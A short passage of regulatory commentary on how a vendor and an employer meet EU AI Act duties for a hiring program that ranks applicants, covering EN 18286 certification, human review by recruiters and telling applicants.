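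The management system is the easiest part to convert. The vendor can keep its existing procedures, add what EN 18286 requires and maintain one system for both standards. That saving is the best argument for getting certified early. The vendor would still have to show that the program itself meets Articles 9 to 15, mostly without cited standards unless CEN and CENELEC finish them in time.

The employer can't rely on the certificate for its own duties either. It still has to make sure that its recruiter is competent and has time to read 60 applications, and it still has to tell applicants that a program ranked them. When the employer compares products in 2028, it should ask first for the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use, since these concern the program that its recruiters will use.
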